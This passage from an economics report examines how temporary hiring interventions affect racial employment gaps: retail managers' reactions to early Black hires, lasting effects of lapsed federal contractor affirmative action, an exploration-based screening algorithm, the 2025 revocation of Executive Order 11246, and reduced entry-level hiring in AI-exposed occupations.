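Unlike the firm in the earlier trial-hire example, the retail managers seldom gave up on a group for good. In the first round of hiring after a bad start, they were 15 percentage points less likely than other managers to hire a Black worker. After twelve rounds, or about two and a half years, the share who had hired at least one Black worker since their first experience was only 5 points lower than among other managers. They chose from changing shortlists, so they could still hire a strong Black candidate despite a low estimate of the group, as in Komiyama and Noda's model. That model also predicts that exclusion lasts longer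 where majority candidates are more numerous. The retail data are consistent with this, though the estimates are imprecise. Over the next three rounds, a bad start cut Black hiring by 46% in areas with few Black residents and by 13% elsewhere.

Komiyama and Noda assume that every firm sees how every earlier hire turned out, but the retail managers did not react even to the experiences of other managers in the same store. If that is typical, a subsidised hire may teach only the manager who made it, and its value to other employers would be much smaller than the case for a subsidy assumes.

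Requiring every manager to make one trial hire from a group may also be unwise. About a fifth of these hires would leave within three months, and managers seem to respond more lastingly to a bad start than to a good one, so the policy could leave the group slightly worse off. A record shared by all the managers in a store would help, because it would almost never start with only early departures. Benson and Lepage calculate that an individual manager has a 20–25% chance of losing all of their first Black hires within three months, but that the chance of this happening to all four or five managers in a store is below 1%.

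### Contractors whose duties lapsed

In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson issued Executive Order 11246, which required federal contractors to take "affirmative action" in employment. Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more also had to compare the number of minority workers they employed with the number of qualified people available locally, write a plan with goals and timetables, and make a "good faith" effort to carry it out. Contractors employed about a quarter of the US workforce. Enforcement was light. Inspectors reviewed about 1% of the covered workplaces in 2004, and by 2001 the government had barred only 43 companies from contracts.

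The order was a mild representation rule for jobs, so it was not an early-stage intervention. But because firms often gained and lost contracts, it is one of the few measures whose removal researchers can study across thousands of employers.

*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) uses an event study. It lines up workplaces by the year they first became contractors, then compares the Black share of their employees in each year before and after with the share at workplaces that never had a contract. If the two shares moved together before that year and diverged afterwards, the affirmative action duty that came with the contract is the likely cause. Miller repeated the comparison for workplaces that stopped being contractors and never became contractors again, lining them up by the year they stopped. The data came from reports that private employers filed between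 1978 and 2004, a period in which 36,030 workplaces both gained and lost contractor status.

Before the first contract, the Black share of employees at future contractors moved in line with the share elsewhere. Five years after it, the share had risen 0.8 percentage points more at contractors than elsewhere. In the five years after the duties lapsed, it rose by another 0.8 points, and the gains were still visible more than a decade later. These are small changes in a share that averaged about 14%, but Miller points out that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans.

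A workforce changes slowly, so a lasting gain in the Black share does not by itself show that employers kept hiring differently. Suppose a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year, and its duties as a contractor raise the Black share of new hires by 2 points. After five years, the Black share of all staff is 0.8 points higher. After another five years, that gain shrinks to 0.5 points if the firm returns to its old hiring practices and grows to 1.3 points if it keeps the new ones. Miller found that the share kept growing, so former contractors had probably kept at least some of their new practices. Without data on who joined and who left, Miller could not rule out that they also became better at keeping Black staff.

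The design has several limits, and Miller examines most of them:

- Firms may have given up contracts because they found the duties costly. That would make a fall in the Black share more likely, so it cannot explain the rise.
- Workplaces shrank after losing their contracts, and other staff might have left faster than Black staff. But the pattern was similar at workplaces that grew.
- Firms may have kept their practices because they expected to win another contract. However, a high Black share did not make a first contract more likely, and firms that later won another contract behaved much like those that never did.

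Ending the duties may also have slowed growth in the Black share, which had been rising by about 0.32 percentage points a year before the contracts ended and rose by about 0.17 a year afterwards. Growth did not slow among the smaller group of workplaces that Miller could observe in every year, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Earlier studies found much smaller effects. According to Miller, work by Kurtulus on similar data implies a gain of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within four years. Such studies compared current contractors with other firms, including former contractors. If former contractors keep their gains, this comparison underestimates the rule's effect. Miller also reports that when courts lifted hiring quotas on police departments, the Black share of officers stopped growing but did not fall.

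The result may not apply to recent decades. In *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor study firms that became subject to the order between 2001 and 2014. They find no positive effect on the employment shares of Black workers or other protected groups, or on earnings. Their earlier draft (2022) describes an event study modelled on Miller's, so method alone is unlikely to explain why the results differ.

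### Why the laboratory result was different

In Dianat and colleagues' experiment, firms went back to hiring fewer purple workers when the subsidy ended. The contractors, unlike the laboratory firms, could get better at judging applicants, and Miller thinks this explains part of the lasting gain. If an employer can judge white applicants more accurately than Black ones, few Black applicants stand out, so it hires few of them. A rule that makes it hire more Black workers gives it a reason to train its recruiters, develop job tests or build links with new schools and agencies. Once it has paid for these, it has little reason to drop them when the rule ends.

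The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Contractors used more formal selection methods than similar firms, and large employers, which also screen applicants more thoroughly, tended to have higher shares of Black employees. But Miller cannot rule out other causes, such as employers revising their low opinion of Black workers or Black employees recommending friends. If screening is the main cause, the order would have less effect once most large firms had professional recruiters for other reasons. This might explain the lack of an effect after 2001, though nobody has shown that it does.

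The two results also concern gaps with different causes. In the laboratory, too few purple workers invested for firms to gain by hiring them without a subsidy. Miller doubts that better preparation explains the gains at contractors, because individual employers winning or losing contracts hardly changed the prospects of a young person choosing what to study. The contractor data therefore suggest that a temporary rule can have permanent effects when the obstacle is how employers find and judge people. They provide little evidence about whether such a rule can end a gap that persists because members of a group do not expect to benefit from preparation.

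### An algorithm that tries unfamiliar applicants

Half of the retail managers hired seven people or fewer during the study, so they had little chance to correct a bad start. A company that handles thousands of applications could learn much more if it used all its records and kept trying kinds of applicants it knew little about. *Hiring as Exploration*, by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, tests this idea on applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company, which numbered nearly 90,000 over 40 months, according to MIT Sloan. Of the few applicants who passed the résumé screen, 10% accepted a job offer.

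An ordinary screening algorithm learns which kinds of résumé led to hires in the past and selects similar ones. The exploration algorithm adds a bonus to each estimate, which is larger for applicants about whom there is less evidence. HR Dive's examples of such applicants are those with unusual degree subjects, regions or work histories.

Suppose the company has interviewed 1,000 people with a common background and hired 100, and has interviewed 20 with a rare background and hired one. The estimated success rates are 10% and 5%, so an ordinary algorithm chooses the common background. If the exploration algorithm adds a bonus of two standard errors (a measure of how uncertain an estimate is) to each rate, the scores become 11.9% and 14.7%, and it chooses the rare background. After 400 interviews with people from the rare background, the uncertainty is much smaller. If the company has hired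 20 of them, the rare background's score falls to 7.2%, and the algorithm goes back to the common one. If it has hired 40, the score is 13.0%, and the algorithm keeps choosing the rare one.

Komiyama and Noda's subsidy uses much the same calculation, but a government pays the bonus. A company with 90,000 applications can itself use what it learns, so it could profit from exploring without a subsidy.

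The researchers compared the exploration algorithm with the company's own decisions and with two ordinary algorithms, one that never changed and one updated after each round of 100 applicants. The exploration algorithm's interviewees were more likely to be hired than the company's, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary algorithms also improved on the company's hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Firms that adopt screening software to save time could therefore unintentionally widen a gap even as their hiring becomes more efficient.

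The study tested the algorithm on past applications, so no applicant got an interview because of it. The company's records show outcomes only for people it interviewed, so the results for everybody else depend on statistical assumptions. The study also measured quality by whether applicants were hired, which reflects the interviewers' judgement and not how well somebody did the job. If the interviewers underrate a group, the algorithm will learn to underrate it too.

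Exploration would not be enough to end a self-fulfilling gap either. If fewer members of a group have prepared, the algorithm will learn that, and the exploration bonus will run out. But if the next cohort prepared better, the algorithm might detect the change sooner, while an employer that had stopped interviewing the group would not find out at all. In an extension, *Hiring as Exploration* simulated changes in applicants' quality over time, and the exploration algorithms learned about them more effectively.

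### What US employers may do since 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025. The law firm Duane Morris states in *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Requirements* (2026) that contractors have had no affirmative action duties based on race or sex since that day. The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which enforced the order, has since removed the regulations that implemented it through a final rule, *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, which took effect on 26 October 2026. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, notes that contractors still have duties towards disabled people and veterans, although the government has narrowed the disability requirements.

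The revocation did not affect Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids all but the smallest private firms to discriminate by race, sex, religion or national origin, both in jobs and in admission to training programmes. Reserving an internship for one group is therefore legally risky for a private US employer, whether or not it has federal contracts. So is using a strict version of Hu and Chen's rule that sets a separate standard for each group. The risk is much lower for measures that do not select by group, such as open internships, subsidies for anyone without experience, or more interviews. An exploration bonus for unusual work histories probably belongs with these, but a bonus for race itself would not.

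It will be hard to learn from this withdrawal. Miller could compare firms that lost their duties in different years, but in 2025 every contractor lost them on the same day. If the Black share at former contractors stays stable, that could mean that the order's effects have lasted, as Miller found for earlier decades, or that the order had already stopped having any effect, as Amano-Patiño and colleagues found for later ones. Some employers may also drop their practices now for fear of a lawsuit, whereas former contractors in Miller's data could keep theirs without much legal worry.

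### Fewer first jobs in occupations exposed to AI

In Hu and Chen's model, a representation rule for internships avoids reducing group A's permanent jobs only if firms would hire more good workers than they can find. Recent payroll data suggest that some occupations no longer meet this condition for new entrants.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP that cover millions of US workers up to June 2026. They find no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025.

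The figure is relative, so it does not mean that 19% of these jobs have disappeared. If employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, a gap of 19% would mean that employment in exposed occupations had fallen by 11%. The cause is disputed. Chandar (2026) describes the findings as "correlations, not causal" in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, a set of slides from July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology firms, and that the economist Torsten Slok attributes the weakness to a labour market in which firms hire and fire few people.

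In the short run, the number of openings matters more for a representation rule than the reason they declined. Where firms want fewer beginners, an extra place for group B is more likely to come at the expense of someone in group A, and the rule will probably meet more opposition. The cause affects how long this lasts, since lower interest rates might bring the jobs back, but not if AI has taken over the work.

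Scarcity may also make the original gap worse, as it does in Bardhi and colleagues' model and de Haan and colleagues' experiment. If entry-level hiring stays weak in exposed occupations, early-stage measures there may be more necessary but also harder to carry out without making someone worse off.
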